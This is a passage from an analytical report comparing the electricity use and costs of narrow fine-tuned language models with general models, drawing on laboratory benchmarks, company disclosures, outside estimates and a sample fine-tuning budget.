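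For meetings, a narrow model can put minutes into a fixed format and summarise short, similar conversations, such as customer calls. It can probably also extract explicit action items, since a statement like "I'll send the figures on Friday" names a task and a date, and the transcript identifies the speaker. A general model is safer when a commitment is implied, when the group changes its mind during an hour-long meeting, or when users ask their own questions about what was said. The evidence doesn't show whether the general model has to be a flagship.

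An error usually does less damage in a summary than in a workbook. A missing action item leaves the rest of the minutes correct, whereas a wrong growth rate can change every later year of a forecast. Software makers can therefore more readily accept a slightly weaker model for meeting summaries, especially if participants read and can correct them.

The largest potential savings, however, are in spreadsheet work. GPT-6 Luna used 3.66 million tokens on an average task in the Vals AI test, about as many as it takes to summarize 350 standard meetings. But narrow models are least ready for this work, and a small general model has already cut the cost of an average task to 14 cents.

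## Energy measured in the laboratory

Researchers measure how much electricity a narrow model saves by running models on chips they own or rent. They mostly test open models, because outsiders cannot install measuring software on the machines that serve closed ones. Comparing suppliers' prices cannot show the saving, since those prices include margins and discounts.

### How researchers measure a request

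NVIDIA's recent chips keep a running total of the energy they use. A researcher reads the total just before and just after a request, and the difference is the energy used in joules (3,600 joules equal one watt-hour, or Wh). The total updates only at intervals, so brief requests are hard to measure. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) therefore used tests of at least 200 output tokens, or about two seconds, and repeated each one ten times. ML.ENERGY, a project that benchmarks the energy use of models, also warns about short workloads. Sorting one complaint is a short workload, so researchers usually measure a thousand or more requests together.

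Most of the studies below used CodeCarbon, a free program that combines the chip's readings with figures for the main processor and memory. It also estimates carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the energy used by the local grid's emissions per unit of electricity. A power meter at the socket would also capture the energy used by fans and lost in the power supply.

Researchers without such readings estimate energy use. *Bigger isn't always better*, which compared nine general models on questions about three long reports, multiplied the hardware's rated power by the running time. Its figures for Qwen3-32B show the weakness of this method. The model spent 168 seconds on questions about a climate report and 165 seconds on questions about a World Bank report, but the estimates are 65 Wh and 16 Wh. Dividing energy by time gives 1,400 watts and 350 watts, so the model apparently ran on four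 chips for the climate questions and one for the World Bank questions.

Studies also differ in which hardware they count. AI Energy Score, a public ranking led by researchers at Salesforce and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts only the energy used by graphics chips. Other studies include the processor, the memory and even idle chips. An idle H100 still draws about 69 watts, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026).

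Batch size can change the result more than any of these choices. In the same H100 tests, processing 64 requests at a time instead of one cut the energy per output token by a factor of 43 to 47. The least efficient combination, Qwen3-32B with one request, used 141 times as much energy per token as the most efficient, a Llama model with 64. These ratios imply that the Llama model serving one request used about 14 times as much energy per token as Qwen3-32B serving 64. A small, narrow model that handles few requests at once can therefore use more energy per token than a larger model that handles many. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports a smaller gain from larger batches, a factor of 3 to 5, over the range it covers.

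Output length matters too. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) fits a straight line to the energy of a batch:

energy = fixed energy + *N* × energy per decoding step

where *N* is the number of output tokens per request. The fixed part, which includes reading the input, weighs heavily when answers are short, so a test with ten-token answers is a poor guide to a 500-token summary. The line holds only within the range tested, up to 512 tokens. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that each further token tends to take more energy than the one before.

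### The first systematic comparison

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024) tested 88 models on ten tasks, four of which involved images. For each task, the researchers chose three datasets and the eight most downloaded suitable narrow models on Hugging Face. They added eight general models, four from Google's Flan-T5 family and four from BLOOMz, a family trained to follow instructions in many languages. They tested the general models on three of the tasks: judging sentiment, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and summarising. They ran each model on 1,000 requests per dataset, ten times, using A100 chips rented from Amazon.

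Among the narrow models, the task affected energy use more than model size did. On average, a thousand text classifications used about 2 Wh, a thousand summaries 49 Wh and a thousand generated images 2,907 Wh. The narrow and general models in the comparison produced these emissions, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 requests.

| Task | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.32 (BERT-base) | 2.66 (Flan-T5-XL), 4.67 (BLOOMz-7B) |
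| Finding an answer in a passage | 0.70 (BERT-large) | 2.36 (Flan-T5-base), 2.34 (BLOOMz-560M) |
| Summarising | 4–10 | 20–30 |

BERT, a Google model from 2018, assigns labels or scores to text but does not write. On sentiment, the narrow BERT model emitted about a fifteenth as much as BLOOMz-7B, which is also far larger. The question-answering row better isolates the effect of scope because its three models are of similar size: BERT-large has about 335 million parameters, Flan-T5-base 222 million and BLOOMz-560M 559 million. In that row, the general models emitted 3.3 to 3.4 times as much as the narrow one. This comparison does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the gap is "orders of magnitude" even after controlling for size.

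Luccioni and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the form of the answer. A BERT classifier only scores two categories, while a general model chooses a word from its whole vocabulary. For summaries, where both kinds of model write text, they attribute most of the difference to model size. The narrow summarisers had at most 600 million parameters, while the general models had up to 11 billion.

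The test set-up limits what the figures can show about application functions. The researchers sent requests one at a time because they expected that many real services could not batch them reliably. Each test used one of the machine's eight chips, but the energy total includes the idle power of the other seven. If an idle A100 draws about as much power as an idle H100, those seven added some 480 watts, more than one A100 uses at full load. In that case, the measured energy depends mostly on how long a request took.

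The summarization tests also used very short texts. The general models received about 50 tokens on average and wrote 8 to 14, whereas the standard meeting has 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. With so little output, larger models used little extra energy for their size. Flan-T5-XXL has 50 times as many parameters as Flan-T5-base but used only about three times as much energy. The general models, all now several generations old, were more accurate on average at judging sentiment than the narrow ones. The narrow models' accuracy varied widely, so some would not have been acceptable replacements.

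The emissions are harder to interpret than the energy. Luccioni and colleagues give the grid's carbon intensity as 297.6 grams per kilowatt-hour, but their table of energy and emissions for the general models implies about 140. At 140 grams, the narrow sentiment model's emissions correspond to about 2.3 Wh per 1,000 requests. AI Energy Score measured 0.36 Wh for the same model, with longer texts but a newer chip and no idle chips. Ratios within a study are therefore safer to use than absolute figures from different studies.

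### When running a model overtakes training it

Luccioni and colleagues also calculated how many requests a BLOOMz model must answer before running it has taken as much energy as making it. They divided the energy for training and fine-tuning by the energy per request.

| Model | Training (kWh) | Fine-tuning (kWh) | Energy per request (Wh) | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-560M | 10,505 | 543 | 0.054 | 205 million |
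| BLOOMz-1B | 17,052 | 1,081 | 0.062 | 292 million |
| BLOOMz-3B | 25,634 | 3,242 | 0.073 | 396 million |
| BLOOMz-7B | 51,686 | 7,571 | 0.10 | 593 million |

A service with 10 million requests a day would pass the lowest of these totals in three weeks, but a company that summarises 500 meetings a day would need about 1,100 years. Training a model from scratch for one company's function could therefore easily use more energy than running it ever would.

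Adapting an existing model avoids most of this energy use, because the base model has already been trained. Even BLOOMz's fine-tuning, which covered many tasks and languages, took only 5 to 15 per cent as much energy as its training. Fine-tuning for a single task normally takes far less. The number of requests needed would also change in a modern service, since batching lowers the energy per request and longer answers raise it.

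### Narrow models against Llama 3.1 8B

*Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues, 2025), written for UNESCO and University College London, compares narrow models of 61 to 570 million parameters with the general model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured energy use with CodeCarbon on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 Ti, a graphics card made for home computers. The narrow models' scores are averages for each task.

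| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, Wh per request | Narrow models, Wh per request | Llama's score | Narrow models' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.122 | 0.008 | 70.5 | 74.2 |
| Translating | 0.112 | 0.003 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| Answering questions | 0.025 | 0.001 | 90.0 | 92.7 |

Verdadero and colleagues report that the narrow models used 15 to 50 times less energy. The scores in the table are percentages on BERTScore, which Garg and colleagues also used for stories and which can miss factual errors. The table covers data similar to the narrow models' training examples. The narrow models' quality fell on less familiar data, and the researchers found them less suitable for applications that combine several tasks.

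The translation models' smaller size could explain the whole energy saving. They have about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and used about a thirty-seventh as much energy. Llama is the large model in this comparison, but it is small by Belcak and colleagues' definition. Verdadero and colleagues did not test a smaller general model or a fine-tuned Llama, so their results don't show how much narrow training contributed.

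The report is best known for a different figure, a saving of "up to 90%". According to its summary, the saving comes from replacing a general model with narrow ones in tasks such as translation and summarising. The body of the report calculates the figure differently. It takes the energy used by a request to explain reinforcement learning, a method of training AI, and multiplies it by 350 million, an estimate of how many times a day people ask ChatGPT to explain something.

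| Model | 300-word answers, MWh per day | 150-word answers, MWh per day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 278.5 | 141.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 133.9 | 65.4 |
| Small model | 60.5 | 29.0 |

The drop from 278.5 to 29.0 is a saving of 90 per cent, but it combines a smaller model with answers half as long. The smaller model alone saves 78 per cent, and halving the length of Llama's answers saves 49 per cent without changing the model. Explaining any concept a user might name is also a general task. The small models listed in the appendix are for summarising, translating and finding answers in a passage, and none is an obvious candidate for this task. The direct tests on narrow tasks gave larger savings (a 15-fold reduction is 93 per cent).

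Compression stores a model's weights with fewer digits. In the direct tests, it reduced Llama's energy use by 22 to 44 per cent on average, depending on the method, with little change in quality. A software maker could compress a general model without collecting any examples of the task.

### Energy and quality across general models

If a small general model is good enough, most of the saving may be available without narrow training. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this. It compares 39 general models on German-language work for public authorities: summarising documents, answering questions about them and listing their topics. The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, the German state's security printer.

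Average energy per request ranged from 0.65 Wh for Teuken 7B to 40.6 Wh for DeepSeek R1, a factor of 63. Quality varied much less. On listing topics, for example, the best score was about twice the worst. Gemma2 9B ranked fifth of the 39 models on average quality and used 0.77 Wh. On questions, it scored 0.693 with 0.24 Wh, while the leader, Mistral Large 2.1, scored 0.704 with 1.86 Wh. A score difference that small may be due to chance. Models with up to 20 billion parameters were among both the best and the worst, so a developer could not have picked Gemma by its size.

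Dalerci and colleagues estimated most of this energy rather than measuring it. They used EcoLogits, a program that calculates energy use from a model's total and active parameters and the number of output tokens. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, the parameter counts were also guesses. Because the calculation assumes that larger models use more energy, the estimates cannot be used as evidence that they do. In 31 test runs with CodeCarbon, the measured energy was typically 0.9 times the estimate, but ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 times.

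The worst underestimates were for listing the topics in documents of about 19,000 words, because EcoLogits ignores the energy used to process the input. The estimates were close for summaries of the same documents, which required much more output. The error matters most for functions with long inputs and short outputs, such as extracting a few action items from a transcript.

### Separating the causes

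A narrow model can differ from a flagship in its size, its scope, the form and length of its answers, and whether it reasons before answering. Each comparison below changes one of these and keeps the others as similar as the data allow. The size comparison comes from *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), the answer-length comparison comes from Verdadero and colleagues, and the rest use figures from the AI Energy Score leaderboard.

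| Change | Models | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | Qwen2.5, from 14 billion to 0.5 billion | Falls almost in proportion |
| Narrower training | xLAM-7b-r instead of Mistral-7B | None |
| Scoring labels instead of writing | GPT-2 medium for sentiment instead of T5-base | Falls to about a fifth |
| Answers half as long | Llama 3.1 8B, from 400 to 200 words | Falls by 54% |
| Reasoning switched off | Five models with up to 14 billion parameters | Falls to between 1/46 and 1/697 |

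Each Qwen model processed 64 input tokens and generated 256. The energy gap between smaller and larger models may be wider in ordinary use, because larger models also tend to generate longer replies. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) found this even in replies to "thank you".

Narrow training by itself did not save energy. In the text-generation test, Salesforce's xLAM-7b-r, which is trained to call software tools, used 19.17 Wh per 1,000 requests, while Mistral-7B, a general model of the same size, used 19.13 Wh. This is consistent with how dense models work, since they use all their parameters for every token regardless of what they were trained to do.

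A narrow model can save energy at a given size if it scores labels instead of writing them. GPT-2 normally generates text, but developers can replace its last layer with one that scores a few categories. A version of GPT-2 medium adapted this way for sentiment used 0.80 Wh per 1,000 texts, while T5-base, which has fewer parameters but writes its answer, used 4.13 Wh. The real advantage may be smaller, because T5-base used almost the same energy for summaries (4.23 Wh), which suggests that the test made it write more than a one-word label. Complaint sorting could save energy this way, but formula repair and meeting summaries could not, because their output is text.

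### The length of the input and the answer

Verdadero and colleagues measured the energy Llama 3.1 8B used with prompts and answers of different lengths. A request with a 400-word prompt and a 400-word answer used 1.03 Wh. Halving the prompt reduced this by 5 per cent, while halving the answer reduced it by 54 per cent. Instructing a general model to be brief can therefore save as much energy as replacing it with a model half the size, if the shorter answer is still useful.

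These figures also suggest that reading a long transcript may take more energy than Ruf and Detyniecki's measurements imply. In these figures, an output word took only about ten times as much energy as an input word, while Ruf and Detyniecki measured ratios of 150 to 850 between output and input tokens. At a ratio of ten, reading the transcript of the standard meeting would take two thirds of the energy, compared with 2 to 12 per cent at their ratios. Part of the difference is probably because each output token takes more energy to generate when the prompt is longer. The ratio matters for narrow models because a model trained to write shorter summaries still has to read the whole transcript.

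Some general models write far more than the task requires. When Dalerci and colleagues asked for a short list of topics, the weakest models produced 20 to 60 times as much text as expected. Mistral Large 2.1, which did best on questions, wrote 21 times the expected amount. Fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples would probably prevent this, and so would choosing a general model that follows the instruction, such as the Gemma models, which wrote only 1.26 times the expected length on average.

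### Reasoning

Reasoning adds output tokens before the answer begins. In December 2025, AI Energy Score published tests of 40 open models on the same hardware and prompts. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reports that models with reasoning used on average 30 times as much energy as models without it. An earlier version of the story, published by Bloomberg (2025) under the same title, gave the factor as 100.

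| Model | Parameters | Without reasoning, Wh per 1,000 requests | With reasoning, Wh per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 12 | 547 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 4 | 1,479 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 3 billion | 18 | 12,791 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 18 | 9,462 |
| gpt-oss, largest version | about 120 billion | 5,313 (low setting) | 8,504 (high setting) |

Reasoning can make a small model use more energy than a much larger one. With reasoning on, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 used more energy than the largest gpt-oss model on its high reasoning setting. Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning used 31 times as much energy as Llama 3.1 8B without it. A software maker that replaces a large model with a small one and leaves reasoning on could therefore increase its energy use.

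The highest ratios partly reflect very short answers in the tests without reasoning. Phi-4 used about 66 joules per request in those tests, enough to generate only about 20 tokens if the chip drew 300 watts and served one request at a time. On the same assumptions, its energy use with reasoning corresponds to nearly 10,000 tokens. Adding that much reasoning to a 500-token meeting summary would multiply the output by about 20, compared with about 500 for a 20-token answer.

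Other tests produced smaller ratios. *Researchers confirm reasoning models that generate more tokens have a bigger environmental footprint* reports that reasoning raised the emissions of the 8-billion-parameter Deep Cogito model from 56 to 372 grams on the same questions. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) found that, on consumer hardware, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters used about ten times as much energy per request as similar models because it reasons by default. *MÖVE* estimated that Qwen3 4B, whose output was 89 per cent reasoning, used 14 times as much energy as Gemma2 2B. In the largest pair, by the same estimates, DeepSeek R1 used only 1.7 times as much as Mistral Large 3.

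Many general models let a developer turn reasoning off or down, which saves this energy without any training. Fine-tuning is useful if the model then makes too many mistakes and training on examples of the task can correct them. On harder questions, reasoning may improve accuracy enough to justify the energy used by the extra tokens. The 70-billion-parameter Deep Cogito reached 84.9 per cent accuracy with reasoning on, the highest in its comparison. Running it caused about a third less carbon emissions than running a DeepSeek R1 model of the same size, which scored 78.9 per cent.

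## Energy reported for services in operation

A busy service runs many requests on each chip at once, and only its operator can measure how much electricity the requests use. Two companies have published figures for the energy used per request. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain the method. In August, Google published a measurement for its Gemini assistant with a full account of its method.

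### Google's measurement

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They metered the power supplies of the machines that run Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts.

| Part of the service | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
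| Processors and memory of the host machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |

The total includes the supporting models that classify prompts, route them and rank answers. It leaves out training, the external network and the user's device. Counting only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, gives 0.10 Wh. Laboratory measurements that count only the chips therefore need scaling up, by a factor of 1.72 according to Google's figures, before they can be compared with measurements of a service.

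Calling Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt a "median" is a little misleading, because it is the average for one unnamed model. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Google does not say how long the prompts or answers were.

The median Gemini prompt used 33 times as much energy in May 2024 as it did a year later. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of its machines. Some of the improvement may come from moving users to smaller models, since Google lists distilled models such as Gemini Flash among the causes. A narrow model that used a fifteenth as much energy per prompt as the Gemini median in May 2024 would have used about twice as much as the median a year later, unless its operator had also made improvements.

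### Mistral's life-cycle study and the disclosures of 2026

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports emissions rather than energy use. Generating a 400-token answer with the company's assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, including a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers. Two consultancies reviewed the study.

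Converting this emissions figure into watt-hours requires knowing the electricity supply. If all the emissions came from electricity at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the average for the grids that Google's data centres used in 2024, the answer would have taken 3.3 Wh. At 57 grams, a figure Luccioni and colleagues used for French power, it would have taken 20 Wh. Both estimates are too high because a significant part of the emissions comes from manufacturing. Mistral AI also reports that emissions are roughly proportional to model size for a given number of tokens.

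Earth911's 2026 guide, *Your AI Carbon Footprint*, lists only OpenAI and Google as having published energy figures per query. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, measures open models on known hardware and estimates the energy use of each closed model from the open models that perform most like it. It has every model process the same number of tokens, which makes energy per token comparable but hides any saving from a model that writes shorter answers.

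### Estimates from outside

The research group Epoch AI estimated ChatGPT's energy use in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). The estimate is for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.

1. GPT-4o has about 100 billion active parameters, so each token takes 200 billion operations.
2. An answer has 500 tokens, which makes 10¹⁴ operations.
3. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed the answer would take 0.1 seconds of one chip's time.
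4. Chips reach only about 10 per cent of that speed in practice, so it takes one second.
5. Each chip, with its share of the server and the data centre, can draw 1,500 watts and draws about 70 per cent of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 Wh.

Epoch AI's estimate is a tenth of the widely quoted 3 Wh that Alex de Vries published in 2023, mainly because de Vries assumed 2,000 output tokens. Epoch AI thinks its assumptions err on the high side, but says that other plausible assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

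The 10 per cent in step 4 affects the estimate most and has the least direct evidence. It is the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity in use, not the share of time the chip is busy. Epoch AI checked it against the price of a model of known size. At full speed, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could produce a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B for 22 cents, but suppliers charged $3.50 on average. If suppliers made no profit, that price would imply they used about 6 per cent of the chip's capacity. If their profit margin were just over a third, the figure would be 10 per cent.

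Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) avoided this assumption in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* by starting from published speeds of fully loaded servers. They divided a server's power by the number of tokens it produced per second and added the data centre's overhead. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different answer lengths and power levels. For open models with more than 200 billion parameters and a typical answer of 300 tokens, the median was 0.31 Wh, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

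Four figures fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, but they describe different things, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. Google's includes idle machines, Epoch AI's assumes a longer answer than Microsoft's, and the scope of Altman's is unknown. Together they still make 3 Wh implausible for a short chat. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a newer Epoch AI figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

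### Energy inferred from speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy use of 30 models from public data on their response times. They guessed the hardware and the size of closed models, then multiplied each response time by one request's share of the power, assuming batches of eight. By this estimate, the most demanding models used more than 29 Wh for a long request (10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens), over 65 times as much as the most efficient.

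The spread is partly real, since the highest figures include reasoning models that write thousands of extra tokens. But the method also produces higher energy estimates for slower services. A supplier can save energy by putting more requests in a batch, which slows each answer. Because the method assumes a fixed batch of eight, it counts that delay as extra energy use. By the same study's calculations, increasing the batch from 4 to 16 cuts the energy per prompt by more than two thirds.

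Some estimates from an earlier version of the study show how much energy use depends on the service. For the long prompt, the estimates are 11.6 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 1.6 Wh for the same size of Llama 3.3. The estimate for GPT-4o mini, a small general model, is 2.1 Wh, compared with 1.8 Wh for the full GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues attribute the small model's higher estimate to the older A100 chips they assume it runs on. If they are right, choosing a smaller model can increase energy use when the supplier runs it on less efficient hardware. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o mini is slow for its size, and that running a model slowly can make it cheaper to serve, so its higher estimate may be an artefact.

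### The standard meeting

None of the chat figures suits a meeting summary, which has a similar amount of output but far more input. Adapting Epoch AI's estimate to the standard meeting takes these assumptions:

- The model has 100 billion active parameters and does no reasoning before it answers.
- Writing the summary takes 0.29 Wh, as in the chat estimate.
- Reading the 10,000-token transcript takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The chip reaches 40 per cent of its rated speed, because it processes the input in parallel, and draws full power. That is about five seconds at 1,500 watts, or 2.1 Wh.
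- Attention adds little in a model this large.

The total is 2.4 Wh, eight times the chat figure. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation for the same lengths also gives 2.4 Wh. Jegham and colleagues give a lower figure for GPT-4o, 1.8 Wh, even though it covers three times as much output. A range of 1 to 3 Wh seems reasonable for a large general model of that generation.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the same arithmetic gives 0.19 Wh. There is a better way to check this one. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, fitted a formula to measurements of 13 dense models on H100 chips, with an average error of 12 per cent. Their breakdown for Llama 3.1 8B implies

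energy in joules ≈ 0.0178 × *I* + 0.000034 × *O* × (*I* + *O*/2) + 0.025 × *O*

where *I* and *O* are the numbers of input and output tokens. The terms cover reading the input, consulting the stored cache for each new token, and the rest of the work on each new token. The last term is so small that the measurements must come from batched serving. For the standard meeting, the three come to 178, 175 and 12 joules, or 0.10 Wh in all. Multiplying by Google's 1.72 for everything besides the chips gives 0.17 Wh, close to the other estimate.

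A narrow model with 8 billion parameters would use about a thirteenth as much energy per meeting as the large general model, if both ran in busy shared services. A general model of the same size as the narrow one would use no more energy than it. For 500 meetings a day, replacing the large model with either would save about 1.1 kilowatt-hours a day.

The formula also implies that halving the summary to 250 tokens would cut total energy use by about a quarter, because reading the transcript takes half of the energy and that amount would not change.

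### Workbooks and agents

An agent calls its model after every step and sends the whole history each time. According to figures that Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite, the median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent has 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. The service has already processed about 63,000 of the input tokens and can reuse them from its cache. On Llama 3.1 8B, such a request would take 1,788 joules without the cache and 669 with it. The cached request would still take 4.8 times as much energy as one with only the 5,000 new tokens, because the model uses the entire history to generate each output token.

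One message from a user can set off many such calls. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted the tokens from eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96 per cent of them reread from the cache. Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so he used three outside methods to estimate about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290), roughly 600 times the energy of the median Gemini prompt.

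His median session took about 600 Wh. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated his own median session at 41 Wh, with 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. Couch assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token because Anthropic charges five times as much for it, an assumption he calls "pretty silly". The sessions also differed greatly in length, so the two results don't conflict.

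Work on a large workbook is more like this than like a chat. GPT-6 Luna used an average of 3.66 million tokens per Vals AI task, which would take about 190 Wh at Hausfather's average of 53 Wh per million tokens. A small general model should use less, perhaps 30 to 40 Wh if his price-based ratio between small and large models holds. At either figure, one workbook task would use as much energy as a hundred or more short chats.

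Google's median largely leaves out this kind of use. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very high token counts would have distorted the average. It describes an ordinary prompt fairly, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. The long requests that have little effect on the median are also the ones where a cheaper model could save the most.

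### Laboratory and service conditions compared

Oviedo and colleagues collected published energy figures for the same models under different conditions and, where possible, converted them to equivalent values for H100 chips and eight-bit weights. All the figures are in watt-hours (Wh) per request, for ordinary chat lengths.

| Model | Without batching | Tests that imitate a busy service | Oviedo and colleagues' estimate |
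|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | – | 0.63 |

The 1.01 figure comes from AI Energy Score, which runs one request at a time. The other two unbatched figures are estimates by the International Energy Agency. Oviedo and colleagues conclude that such figures overstate the energy used in large services by a factor of 4 to 20. They work for a company that sells these services, but the independent tests in the third column support their conclusion.

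Batching lowers the energy per request for both small and large models, so it shrinks the difference in watt-hours much more than the ratio. In tests that imitate a busy service, Llama 3.1 405B used about five times as much energy as the 70-billion-parameter version, which is close to the ratio of their sizes. The laboratory ratios between narrow and general models may therefore hold in a shared service if both models run with equally full batches. Using the narrow model would then save a fraction of a watt-hour per request.

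Newer chips can also reduce energy use. NVIDIA's B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per second as an H100 in one standard test, though it also draws more power. Oviedo and colleagues expect hardware and cooling together to cut energy use by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. A narrow model benefits as much as a general-purpose one if its operator buys the new chips, but a company that keeps an old server for a single function misses these savings.

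Mixture-of-experts models narrow the ratio, but less reliably than their active parameters suggest. Mixtral 8x22B has about twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B and uses a little over a quarter of them at a time. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that it uses a third less energy than the Llama model, but its measured energy use is about twice as high as Llama's. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, but they estimate that it uses more energy than the dense Llama 3.1 405B. This fits the theory that a full batch cancels most of a mixture-of-experts model's saving in memory traffic.

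### Idle servers and personal devices

A narrow model can use more energy per task than a large general one if its machine is idle for most of the day. One example is the company that keeps an H100 running all day so that its narrow 8-billion-parameter model can summarise 500 meetings. At about 3.5 seconds each and the chip's rated 700 watts, a meeting takes at most 0.7 Wh. The chip idles at about 69 watts for the rest of the day, which adds 3.2 Wh per meeting. The total is 3.9 Wh for the chip alone, compared with 2.4 Wh for the large general model including its server and cooling. The company would need to summarise more than 900 meetings a day to match the large model's energy use per meeting, and more still if it counted its own server and cooling.

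Renting the chip by the hour or sharing a base model with other functions would avoid most of this. Low utilisation also affects large suppliers. Elsworth and colleagues name it as one source of their highest figures per prompt.

A user's own computer needs no extra standby power if it is on anyway, but it serves one person and can rarely process requests in batches. Verdadero and colleagues measured 1.03 Wh for a 400-word prompt and a 400-word answer from Llama 3.1 8B on a home graphics card. By Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula, the same request would take about 0.01 Wh on an H100 in a busy service, or 0.02 Wh including the server and cooling. The home computer therefore used more than 50 times as much. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, also argues that running a model on one's own desk usually takes more energy per token. A laptop draws far less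 power than a gaming card. If it drew an extra 30 watts for two minutes to summarise a meeting, it would use 1 Wh, which is less than the large general model would use but about five times as much as a shared small one. Privacy or offline use may justify the extra energy.

### The missing comparison

No supplier has published the energy used by a narrow model and a general one for the same feature in a live application. Google includes the small models that classify and route prompts in its total but does not list them separately. OpenAI and Google give figures only for chat assistants, not for features such as summarising a meeting or repairing a formula, and neither company states the number of tokens. The outside estimates do not account for whether an answer was good enough to use. If a narrow model fails on one request in five and passes those requests to a larger model, each of them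 uses energy in both models.

A software maker that has replaced a general model with a narrow one could test whether the change saves energy by sending a random half of its requests to each model for a month. It would have to count idle hours, retries and corrections for both models, and it would need the supplier's energy data for the general model. Google already records energy by model and by job, so it could run this test on its own products without new equipment.

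## The full cost of building and running a narrow model

Electricity is a small part of what a software maker pays for a language model. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2.4 Wh that a large general model needs for the standard meeting costs about a twentieth of a cent, while the list price of a flagship model for that meeting is 10 cents. The rest of the price covers chips, staff, earlier training and profit. A company that builds a narrow model takes on some of these costs and pays many of them before the model handles its first request.

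### Building the model

Adapting an existing model takes little computing. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed LoRA training at $1.463 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-9B, one of Alibaba's open general models, and $0.737 for the 4-billion-parameter version. Ten thousand standard meetings and their summaries contain 105 million tokens, so one pass through them would cost $154 on the larger model. Developers usually make several passes and try several settings, so 15 passes in total is a reasonable estimate.

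The training examples may be free if the function already runs on a general model and the company has kept its logs. Otherwise, Claude Fable 5.2 could write 10,000 summaries for $1,000. GPT-6 Luna could write them for $12.50, but the narrow model would be learning from a weaker model. Neither price includes the transcripts or permission to use them.

Staff cost far more than computing. The last two amounts in this budget are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own.

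| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Example summaries | 10,000 from Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 15 passes on Qwen3.5-9B | $2,300 |
| Checking the results | 500 summaries, 15 minutes each, at $60 an hour | $7,500 |
| Engineering | One person for one month | $15,000 |
| Total | | $25,800 |

Training a model from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning one. Spheron, which rents out chips, listed its own H100s at $2.01 an hour in mid-2026 and a competitor's at about $2.69. At those rates, the 86,000 chip-hours JetBrains used to train Mellum would cost between $173,000 and $231,000, or 75 to 100 times the fine-tuning bill above. These figures exclude the data, the staff and any failed attempts.

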